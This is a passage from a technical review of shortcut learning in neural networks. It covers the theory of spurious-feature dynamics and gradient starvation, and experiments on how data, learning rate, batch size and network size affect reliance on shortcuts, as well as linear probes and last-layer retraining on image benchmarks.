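For the timing, they reduce the dynamics to one representative neuron with a core weight, a spurious weight and an output weight equal in size to the spurious weight. Let g = log(p/(1 − p)). Without a core weight, the spurious weight rises steadily to √g and stays there. At that point the loss slopes add up to 2p(1 − p), exactly as in the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, and the squared output weight is g. A small core weight w₀ therefore grows exponentially at the rate

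R = 2p(1 − p)g,

and it reaches the size of the spurious weight at time

log(√g/w₀)/R.

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01:

| p | 4p(1 − p) | g | R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.0040 | 6.91 | 0.0138 | 404 |

At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, these times range from about 250 to 8,100 steps. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.999 makes the minority 100 times rarer, but the crossing takes only 32 times as long because the larger output weight partly offsets the weaker gradients. Making the starting weight w₀ ten times smaller has less effect, adding 5.8 time units at p = 0.9 and 167 at p = 0.999. Training from small random weights also adds the time the spurious weight takes to reach √g.

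These numbers are probably optimistic, because the one-neuron model assumes the core weight grows at the upper bound given by the proof. The crossing could therefore come later than the formula predicts. The model also puts both features in one neuron, while in the simulations different neurons hold them.

Growth in the core weight would explain the simulated fall in the spurious weights better than LaBonte and Muthukumar's suggestion that these weights overshoot their equilibrium and then shrink. In their one-neuron model, the spurious weight approaches the equilibrium without overshooting, and it falls only once the core weight has grown. Setting the growth of the spurious weight to zero in that model gives the same balance condition as the two-score model. As the core part of the score grows, the spurious part should therefore shrink from g towards g/2, or from 2.20 towards 1.10 at p =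 0.9. This would also explain why the fall stops short of zero.

### Why neurons that hold the shortcut stop learning

Qiu and colleagues offer a reason why different neurons should hold the two features. They consider a neuron whose core weights are too small to affect whether it is active, such as one in the XOR task that is active exactly when x₃ = +1. The gradient on its weight for x₁ is an average of y·x₁ over those inputs, weighted by the slope of the loss. Since y = −x₁x₂, the product y·x₁ is −x₂, which is +1 as often as −1 in both the majority and the minority. The average is therefore zero, and the same holds for x₂, so the neuron receives no gradient towards the core feature, however many examples the network gets wrong.

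This result requires the core feature to be a product. If a single input determined the label, that input would correlate with the label on its own, and the neuron would start to use it. The proof also assumes that the network already consists of a spurious part and a core part, and that the core part responds with the same strength to every input.

The lemma has another gap when the spurious feature is a product of two or more inputs. It assumes that the neuron's core weights add up to less than each of its spurious weights. If the spurious feature is a single input, this guarantees that the core inputs cannot switch the neuron on or off. With two or more spurious inputs, their contributions can cancel. For example, with two spurious weights of 1 and a core weight of 0.5, the spurious contributions cancel half the time, and the core input then determines whether the neuron is on.

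The noise inputs in the XOR task weaken the result in a similar way. They occasionally bring a neuron's sum close enough to zero for x₁ and x₂ to change its sign, so the core gradient is exponentially small rather than exactly zero. The one-neuron model and the lemma therefore conflict. In the model, the core weight grows exponentially inside a neuron that the shortcut dominates, but according to the lemma it should hardly grow there. The simulations fit the lemma better, since the core weight appears in neurons whose spurious weight has become small.

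If the lemma holds roughly in practice, the spurious neurons use up part of the network's capacity, and Qiu and colleagues note that a small network might never learn the core feature. Nobody has proved that the two groups of neurons form and stay apart under ordinary training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), another theory of shortcut learning, assumes separate groups of core and shortcut neurons.

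### Gradient starvation

The idea that one feature can deprive another of gradient predates these proofs. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They suggested that this might help networks generalise by favouring simple explanations.

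Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrate this effect with two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden neurons learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They then shift the points slightly, so that a vertical line narrowly separates the classes. The network now uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary. Once the network classifies every point confidently from the horizontal coordinate, little gradient remains for learning to use the vertical one.

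No point in this example contradicts the horizontal coordinate, so the example corresponds to p = 1. The factor 4p(1 − p) tends to zero as p approaches 1, so starvation is the extreme case of the slowdown. When p is below 1, minority examples always leave some gradient for the core feature.

In their formal theory, which covers a slightly different setting, Pezeshki and colleagues approximate a very wide network by a model that is linear in its weights, and they train it with weight decay. A "feature" in this model is a pattern of variation across the training examples, which need not match anything a person would name, such as a background. Its strength measures how easily the network can fit it. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens, to a first approximation, when two features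 overlap slightly and differ in strength.

The definition compares where training ends up on different datasets, and does not track gradients over time. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking from one step to the next. With weight decay, the loss of the linearised model has a single minimum, so more training cannot undo this kind of starvation. In the XOR task, by contrast, the core feature needs more training time.

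Pezeshki and colleagues propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores. This removes the interaction between examples in the linearised model, and in the experiment with points in a plane, the network learned the curved boundary again. The penalty resembles the losses that Puli and colleagues designed to keep margins equal. Lim and colleagues found that controlling margins does not fully solve the problem.

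### Learning directions that do not predict the label

In all the accounts so far, a network learns the spurious feature because it predicts the label in training. Two analyses show that networks can also put weight on directions that don't predict the label at all, and so aren't spurious features. These directions correspond to p = ½, where the best spurious weight in the two-score model is zero and 4p(1 − p) is 1.

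In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) build each input as a weighted sum of many orthogonal feature vectors. The weights on the core features have the sign of the label, while those on the background features lie between 0 and 1 regardless of the label. A two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights learns to separate the classes.

Early in training, most of the relevant neurons come to respond to one class and stay inactive on the other. Suppose a neuron responds to the positive class and a background feature has an average value of 0.5. Each positive example that still produces a gradient adds a multiple of its input, including the background, to the neuron's weights. In a linear network, the negative examples would subtract the same amount of background on average. In a ReLU network, the neuron is inactive on negative examples, so nothing cancels the additions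 and the background weight builds up. Zhang and colleagues prove that this buildup happens even with weight decay, and that it does not happen in a linear network in the same setting.

In the shifted test data, background values lie between −1 and 0. They now lower the neuron's sum and can switch the neuron off, which also removes its response to the core features. The error on data like the training set tends to zero, but the error on the shifted data does not.

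The argument depends on the background having a nonzero average in training. If its values were positive as often as negative, the positive examples would add nothing on average, at least at first. Many real backgrounds probably do have a nonzero average, since pixel values are rarely centred for each feature separately. Contamination may also explain why the network in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments remained somewhat sensitive to coloured lines even when the lines were unrelated to the label.

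Zhang and colleagues also tested larger networks by training new ones to copy the representations of models such as CLIP, an image model that copes well with changes in the data. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on tests based on ImageNet, a large photo collection, they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Any spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should affect both the originals and the copies, so they do not easily explain the difference. The evidence that contamination explains it is indirect. Neurons in the copies respond to few classes, as the theory requires, and heat maps show weaker responses to the main object when the style of the image changes. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with red borders unrelated to the label, pictures of the learned features show a clear colour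 difference.

In this theory the same neurons hold both the core and background features, whereas in the parity tasks different neurons hold the core and spurious features. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Each core feature in the theory correlates with the label by itself, so a neuron that already has weight on the background still receives a gradient toward the core feature. Networks therefore do not always use separate neurons, and the case for separate neurons is strongest when the core feature emerges only from a combination of inputs.

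Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, identify the randomness of training as another way for irrelevant directions to gain influence. In their task, the target depends on only a few directions of a random input. They train a two-layer network, with about as many hidden neurons as input dimensions, on one new example at a time. They split each neuron's weights into a part along the relevant directions and a part along the irrelevant ones.

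Each example moves every neuron's irrelevant weights along the same random direction, by an amount that depends on the network's error on that example. All neurons share this error, so their irrelevant weights drift partly together. The network's output averages over neurons, which would largely cancel the effects of independent irrelevant weights but does not cancel this shared drift.

Demir and Doğan measure the drift with the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the irrelevant weights of different neurons. The largest eigenvalue is about 4 for random initial weights, but it was 63 after training a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Spread over the neurons, this is about 5.5% of the variance of the irrelevant weights, but about 40% of the variance of the relevant ones. Halving the input size and width also halved the eigenvalue, so its share per neuron stayed about the same,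 which suggests that the drift is not an effect of small networks. They prove that, in an approximate model of the trained network, the drift can only add to the test error.

In simulations, they kept the directions of the irrelevant weights fixed at their random starting values and trained the rest. Test error was lower than with ordinary training, although the relevant weights grew at a similar rate. Fixing the directions also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in length, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared drift. The simulations used ReLU networks, while the proofs require smoother activation functions. The method also works only if the relevant directions are known in advance. For a real spurious feature, the gradient would add a systematic push to this random drift. A sizeable weight on an input direction is therefore not enough to show that using that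 direction ever reduced the loss.

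## Training experiments that vary the data, the network and the optimiser

The proofs rest on assumptions that researchers can test by training networks, such as separate neurons for the two features. In controlled experiments, researchers add the spurious feature themselves, so they can change one thing at a time, such as how often the feature agrees with the label, how hard it is to learn, or how large a step the optimiser takes.

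### Parity and staircase tasks

Qiu and colleagues trained networks on vectors of +1s and −1s. A few positions determine the core feature, a few others determine the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The features are either parities, which are products of inputs, or staircases. A staircase adds up longer and longer products, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and equals +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A feature's degree is the number of inputs it depends on.

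Staircases are easier to learn than parities because part of the rule predicts the answer better than chance. In a staircase of degree 3, x₁ alone matches the answer on 75% of examples, so a network can learn x₁ first and add the longer products later. In a parity, any single variable or product of only some of the variables matches the answer exactly half the time. Learning time grows polynomially with the degree for staircases and exponentially for parities.

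Most runs used a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons and a batch of 64 new examples at every step, so the network could not memorise exceptions. The main comparisons paired a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10, or a spurious staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14, at p = 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues measured reliance by testing the networks on balanced data and computing the correlation between each network's answers and each feature. A core correlation of 1 means every answer is right. A network that follows only the spurious feature has a core correlation of 0, which is 50% accuracy. They measured presence by refitting the last layer to predict the spurious feature and computing the same correlation for the new answers.

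Networks took longer to reach a core correlation of 0.95 (97.5% accuracy) when the data contained a spurious feature. Simple spurious features caused the longest delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

The delay barely changed with p until about 0.8, and then grew quickly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the spurious gradient overtakes the core gradient only above some value of p, and that spurious neurons become harder to unlearn when p is high. A smooth curve might also explain the results, though, because it would look much like a threshold on a plot. In their calculation, the spurious feature multiplies the core gradient by 4p(1 − p). If training time is inversely proportional to this factor, the core feature takes 1.04 times as long to learn at p = 0.6, 1.6 times at 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99.

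### When the spurious feature stays and when it fades

At high p, adding a regularisation penalty did not remove the spurious feature, and the weights on the spurious neurons stayed large in both the hidden and last layers. At p of about 0.6, the spurious feature became harder to read and its weights shrank as the network learned the core feature.

The fading shows that training can shrink a spurious feature. The Boolean runs used no weight decay by default, so the shrinkage must have come from the loss itself, which means the feature still affects the loss in these networks. The two-score model partly reproduces this result. As the core part of the score grows, the best spurious part halves, from 0.41 to 0.20 at p = 0.6.

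However, the spurious part also halves at high p, so the model does not directly explain why the feature becomes hard to read only at p = 0.6. One plausible reason is that weights producing a score of 0.20 are hard to distinguish from the random initial weights.

### Do separate neurons hold the two features?

In the Boolean runs, some neurons gained large weights on the spurious inputs early and kept them. The others did not, and later learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer mostly took their input from core neurons in the layer below.

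The split also appeared in the staircase task, where the proof about spurious neurons does not apply because x₁ carries information about the label on its own. Separate neurons can therefore form under wider conditions than the proof requires, but nobody has worked out why.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Researchers can't sort the neurons in these networks by their weights on labelled inputs, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons with large weights in each fit. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in both groups. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in both.

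They interpret the small overlap as a sign of separate subnetworks, but chance would produce about the same overlap. Before refitting, 1,622 neurons were active on Waterbirds, and random groups of 135 and 72 drawn from these would share 6 neurons on average. For CelebA, with 1,449 active neurons, the expected overlap is 14. The two features don't favour the same neurons, but these counts don't show that the features avoid sharing neurons.

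*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports a similar test on coloured digits. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three ended up predicting the digit class and a different one predicted the colour. Groups this small would almost always be separate even if the neurons were chosen at random.

### Predictivity against availability

Earlier experiments on simplicity bias changed several properties of a feature at once. In 2020, Shah and colleagues showed that networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, and that adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the network) did not help. But p was 1 in that experiment, so nothing in the data favoured switching to the vehicle. Also in 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that some networks relied more on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label than on a more predictive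 feature with a nonlinear relation.

Hermann and colleagues designed data in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example has a label and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The core number's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut number's sign matches it between 50% and 90% of the time. To build the input, a list of 100 numbers, they multiply each hidden number by its own random direction and by a strength, then add the two results. Raising the shortcut's strength makes it more available without making it more predictive.

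Each network was trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the hidden numbers. Because the core feature is right only 90% of the time, the best possible classifier also uses the shortcut. The shortcut bias therefore measures how much more closely a network follows the shortcut than the best classifier does. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

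When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With the shortcut 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks over-relied on it even when it was only 85% predictive. One trained network had a bias towards the shortcut of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce a bias.

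The result for linear models differs from the proof by Puli and colleagues, in which a linear classifier over-relies on a shortcut with large values, because the data differ. Puli and colleagues include many noise inputs, which let the classifier memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, and no linear classifier can get every training label right. The best linear classifier then has finite weights, and scaling up the shortcut only makes the shortcut's best weight proportionally smaller.

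Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks with an approximate neural tangent kernel. When the features are equally predictive, the ReLU network is biased towards the more available feature, but the linear network is not. The bias first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the theorem predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

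They then tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted 99% of the labels. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. These shifts in accuracy were larger than the best classifier's would be. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on the conflicting images. Similar changes to the data also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet.

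These experiments show that networks can rely on a shortcut more than its predictivity justifies. They provide less evidence about persistence, because Hermann and colleagues measured the networks' bias only after training.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a later paper, reports that simplicity bias has no known generic solution. It proposes removing from each update the part that lies along the network's dominant directions (its top singular vectors), which forces the network to learn from other directions. This was enough for the network to learn complex features on a difficult test problem. It is still unknown whether the method works in larger networks.

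### Input noise and batch size

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* also tests how randomness affects the shortcut. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9 in images whose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The network learned the colour early, and the digit class became dominant later. Adding random noise to every pixel increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise contained no information about the label.

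Noise can have this effect because it hides weak patterns more than strong ones, and digit class accounts for less of the variation in the images (about 17%) than colour does (about 25%). Noise also gives the network more random detail that it can use to memorise the exceptions, as in the proof by Puli and colleagues.

Smaller batches reduced the bias. At the end of full-batch training, which uses every example in every step, the gradients of different examples still separated by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they separated by digit class. Both networks classified every training image correctly. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones, but 90% of those images are in the majority. Even if every error fell on the minority, accuracy on that group would be 71% with full batches and 80.6% with small ones, so these are lower bounds.

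The accompanying theory treats training examples as players in a game who choose between a core strategy and a shortcut strategy. It predicts that, in the long run, full-batch training settles on the shortcut and small-batch training on the core feature. The theory assumes separate subnetworks for the two features, and its treatment of noise partly assumes the result. Noise enters the equations as a rate at which learning dies away, and when learning stops sooner, the network stays closer to its early state, in which the shortcut dominates. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems, but smaller batches also give more steps per pass through the data, so changing the batch size changes the number of steps as well as the randomness.

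### Large learning rates and similar recipes

The experiments in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* vary the learning rate across many datasets and architectures. Unless noted otherwise, each network trains until it classifies every training example correctly and is then tested on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. On a parity task like that of Qiu and colleagues, but with a fixed set of 10,000 examples at p = 0.9, test accuracy rose with the learning rate from 55.3%, barely above guessing, to 85.7%.

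Other settings had similar effects. The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy of a ResNet-18 as the experimenters varied one setting at a time. The value of p is 97.5% for the coloured digits and 90% for the digit-and-object task, in which each image joins a digit to a small photograph and the photograph determines the label. Both tasks have ten classes.

| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Digit and object |
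|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum (reusing part of the previous step) | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Penalty on the weights' absolute size (L1) | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% |
| Penalty on the weights' squared size (L2) | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Loss that emphasises hard examples | 68.2–91.8% | 25.9–40.4% |
| Training that seeks flat minima | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |

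On the coloured digits, every setting has a value at which the network reaches about 90% accuracy. Large learning rates are therefore one of several ways to get there, but they have the advantage of also making networks easier to compress. Combining them with an L2 penalty did slightly better, reaching 94.3% on the coloured digits.

Changing the optimiser removed many of the networks' errors on minority examples, so those errors do not follow from the data and the loss alone. But test accuracy detects reliance on a spurious feature only when that reliance causes errors. The penalties that prevented many errors here are therefore compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a similar regularisation penalty left the spurious feature readable. Both findings also fit the earlier calculation that weight decay does not bring the spurious weight all the way to zero.

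### Why large steps might help

In the proposed mechanism, minority examples produce strong gradients when a network follows the shortcut confidently. A large learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident early in training and these gradients push it away from the shortcut. With a small learning rate the push is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the minority examples.

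In the two-score model, minority examples supply a larger share of the pull on the spurious score as that score grows. With two classes, p = 0.975 and a network that uses only the shortcut, they supply 6.5% of the pull when the score has size 1. At 3.66, which is log(p/(1 − p)), the two groups pull equally, and small steps would settle there. The minority's share is 79% at 5 and 99% at 8. Large steps can carry the score past the balance point, where minority examples dominate the next updates.

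Several observations support this account. Across runs, test accuracy was higher when minority examples had a higher peak share of a batch's loss during training. This is a correlation, and the learning rate could affect both quantities in other ways. At a high learning rate, neurons that responded mainly to the digit early in training continued to do so, while many that responded mainly to colour changed. In one run, a single large gradient update eliminated a neuron's growing use of the shortcut.

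In the Boolean runs, by contrast, almost all spurious neurons stayed spurious. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 in those runs and 0.1 for the networks whose colour neurons changed. Spurious neurons may therefore be permanent only when the learning rate is low, but the tasks and networks also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the difference.

The learning-rate experiments do not support Puli and colleagues' earlier suggestion that large learning rates help by making the margins of majority and minority examples more equal. On coloured digits and on images containing two digits, the average losses of the two groups were closer together in the networks trained with small learning rates, which relied more on the shortcut.

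The early steps seem to matter most. In one test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 gained nearly all the benefit of a high learning rate within the first 1,000 steps, after which the experimenters could lower the rate. On coloured digits, training well beyond perfect training accuracy changed test accuracy very little. This would be expected if the network had memorised the examples that don't fit the shortcut, since almost no training error would then remain to correct it.

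### Network size

Larger networks can memorise more easily. In a 2020 follow-up to the Waterbirds paper, Sagawa and others argued from experiments and theory that overparameterisation (having far more weights than the training set requires) can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. In more recent results, this effect depends on the training recipe. The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracies in the learning-rate experiments for networks of different sizes. In the two-digit images, the dimmer digit determines the label and p is again 97.5%.

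| Network | Coloured digits | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| Small convolutional | 88.2–91.5% | 84.0–94.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% |

On the two-digit images, the largest networks had the worst results of any at their least favourable learning rates and the best of any at their most favourable ones. The choice of learning rate therefore mattered more for them, and they did not inevitably rely on the spurious feature. The table does not isolate the effect of size, because the networks also differ in architecture and in their ranges of learning rates.

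### How many exceptions the network sees

Comparing training on fresh data with training on a fixed dataset helps separate memorisation from other causes. Qiu and colleagues found that networks trained on fresh data kept the spurious feature, so a network can keep it without memorising examples. When they used a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A limited dataset can therefore turn a delay in learning the core feature into lasting errors.

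The compression theory of Marty and colleagues gives an estimate of how many examples a learner needs before the core rule saves more bits on labels than its greater length adds. If the core feature determines every label, a learner that uses only the shortcut needs 0.47 bits per label at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. The learner therefore needs about 5.8 times as many examples at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.9 before switching to the core rule saves bits overall.

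However, more data does not always help. Marty and colleagues also added a watermark to each digit, drawn from a set of random patterns specific to the image's source. A learner must memorise these patterns before it can use them, which can become worthwhile with enough data if the watermarks help predict labels that the digit alone does not determine. The theory therefore predicts that a network uses simple shortcuts on small datasets, the core feature on intermediate ones, and complex shortcuts on large ones.

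*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* changes which examples the network is trained on. Its method first trains a network with emphasis on the easiest examples, so that it learns the shortcut, and then trains another to learn what the first one missed. An example's average loss during training estimates how much a network has to memorise it. The method keeps 10% of the training data, favouring examples that are hard for the shortcut network, and trains an ordinary network on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. MetaShift and UrbanCars contain photographs with misleading surroundings.

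| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10% with the smallest early errors | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| 10% chosen by the method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from lowering p. On Waterbirds, 10% of the data is about 480 images, and the full set contains 240 minority images. If the new set included them all, half of it would be minority examples and p would fall from 0.95 to 0.5. On the coloured digits, p could fall from 0.995 to about 0.95.

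The random subsets are more informative about memorisation. A random 10% has about the same p as the full set but one-tenth as many exceptions. In the two-score model, the reward for using the shortcut depends on p and not on the number of examples, so accuracy should not change. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 19 points, while average accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 96.7%, so a general decline in the network does not explain the drop. The number of exceptions seems to matter separately from p, as it does in the arguments by Nagarajan and colleagues and by Puli and colleagues, where a few exceptions are easy to memorise. A test that varied the number of exceptions and the size of the network together would be more direct.

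### When the shortcut is not learned first

Many methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts without group labels depend on the network learning the shortcut before the core feature. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, marks the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, the marked examples come mostly from minority groups.

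Qiu and colleagues tested four methods of this kind for finding the minority. They scored each method by dividing the number of examples in both its selected group and the true minority by the number in either. The methods worked well on parities, where the network learns the spurious feature long before the core one. They worked poorly on a staircase task with a spurious degree of 10 and a core degree of 14, and on images that paired a cat or dog (core) with a truck or car (spurious). On both, even the best score was below 0.5.

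In these harder tasks, the network learns parts of both features at the same time. Its early mistakes therefore include difficult majority examples as well as the exceptions, so giving those mistakes more weight does not balance the groups. All four methods lowered the core correlation, and on each task one of them did worse than guessing. On the staircase task, ordinary training reached a core correlation of 0.56, and the methods reached between −0.31 and 0.28. On the images, ordinary training reached 0.38, and the methods reached between −0.22 and 0.15.

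Qiu and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks hide the weakness of methods that rely on a first network to capture the shortcut, because the spurious features in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. The memorisation-guided method also relies on such a network, and its four test datasets have simple shortcuts, so its success does not show that the approach works when shortcuts are more complex. Assuming that the first network will capture the shortcut is even less safe because, on the same data, the learning rate can determine whether the network depends on the shortcut heavily or hardly at all.

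### Features that cannot be separated cleanly

In all the experiments with planted shortcuts, researchers have to make the spurious feature separable from the core one so that they can vary it independently. This lets them isolate causes, but it may also make it easier for networks to store the two features in separate neurons. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data may not be separate. In two language datasets, one on whether one sentence follows from another and one on toxic comments, the spurious cue is often a word that also contributes to the meaning. Removing a negative word can change the correct label, and people sometimes disagree about what the label should be. Training on these datasets did not follow the patterns of the Boolean tasks, and nobody fully understands why.

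Another difference is that networks for real images usually start from weights trained on a large photo collection. In Qiu and colleagues' runs on pairs of digits and vehicles, pretrained networks had a low spurious correlation throughout training and were hardly affected by a higher p. On Waterbirds, a network trained from random weights failed to learn the birds at all. Results from small networks trained from scratch may therefore overstate how long a shortcut delays learning of the core feature in practice.

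The learning-rate experiments also include data without planted shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer covered less background and texture when the learning rate was high. Such maps are weaker evidence than changing the background and checking whether the answer changes. On CelebA, where hair colour is a shortcut for gender, raising the learning rate of a pretrained vision transformer increased worst-group accuracy only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Training recipes that remove most of the errors on coloured digits may remove far fewer on photographs.

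## Linear probes and retrained last layers in image classifiers

Unlike inputs in the Boolean tasks, photographs have no specific coordinates that encode the background, so researchers usually study image classifiers by training linear probes on their representations. These probes showed that networks that fail on minority images often represent the core feature well enough to classify those images.

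### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds still represents the background, researchers pass images through the network without changing its weights and record each image's final representation, a vector z of 2,048 numbers. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that φ(w·z + b), where φ is the sigmoid function, estimates the probability that the background is water. They score this linear probe by its accuracy on images not used for fitting, preferably its worst-group accuracy.

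The images used for fitting need equal numbers from each group. In the Waterbirds training set, bird type matches the background in 95% of images, so a background probe fitted on that set could do well using only features of the bird.

A probe can also fit noise. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the representation, so a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of them perfectly. Accuracy on the fitted images is therefore weak evidence about the representation. To check the rest of the procedure, researchers shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score it in the same way, which is called a random-label task. If the refitted probe still beats chance on new images, the procedure is leaking information.

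Another control is to probe an untrained network, which guards against crediting training with information that was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity in a dead fish. Researchers fit the same probe to B copies of the network with random weights and count the number k whose probes score at least as well as the trained network's. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so with 100 copies it cannot fall below about 0.01.

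The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is in the vectors for individual words and survives passing through random layers. Likewise, information about a photograph's background is already in its pixels.

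For image classifiers that start from ImageNet weights, the most useful comparison is with the pretrained network before any training on the new task, because this comparison shows what that training added.

A probe that passes all these controls shows only that the representation encodes the background, because the probe has its own weights, which the network never uses. A probe on the toy network with last-layer weights (3, 0) would pass them even though that network doesn't rely on the background.

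### Turning a probe into a repair

A probe can also predict the label itself, and last-layer retraining fits such a probe on group-balanced data and uses it as the network's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a version called Deep Feature Reweighting. They train the network normally, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a balanced subset of the validation images. The subset contains every image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. Because it has few images relative to the dimension of the representation, they add an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and average the results of ten fits.

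| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

In this CelebA task, the label is whether a person is blond and the spurious feature is gender, the reverse of the task in the learning-rate experiments. Blond men make up 1% of the training images. For comparison, group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the loss on its worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It requires group labels for every training image, whereas last-layer retraining requires them only for the validation images.

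Retraining the last layer leaves the representation unchanged, so the original networks must already have represented birds and hair colour well. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this to examine what group DRO changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each network, it was 91.1% and 90.0% respectively. Across their datasets, no method designed to protect small groups kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points after retraining, so these methods seem to work mainly by giving the last layer better weights.

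Weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Weight decay reduced the last layer's reliance on the spurious feature without improving the learned features.

### How much comes from pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without training its other layers on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned all its layers on Waterbirds. For a larger network, pretrained on a collection that includes many of the same bird types, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Waterbirds is weak evidence that networks learn the core feature during ordinary training on biased data, because pretraining supplies most of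 it.

Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appears on its usual background (p = 1). Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with plain grey backgrounds. Much of the network's ability to recognise birds probably came from ImageNet.

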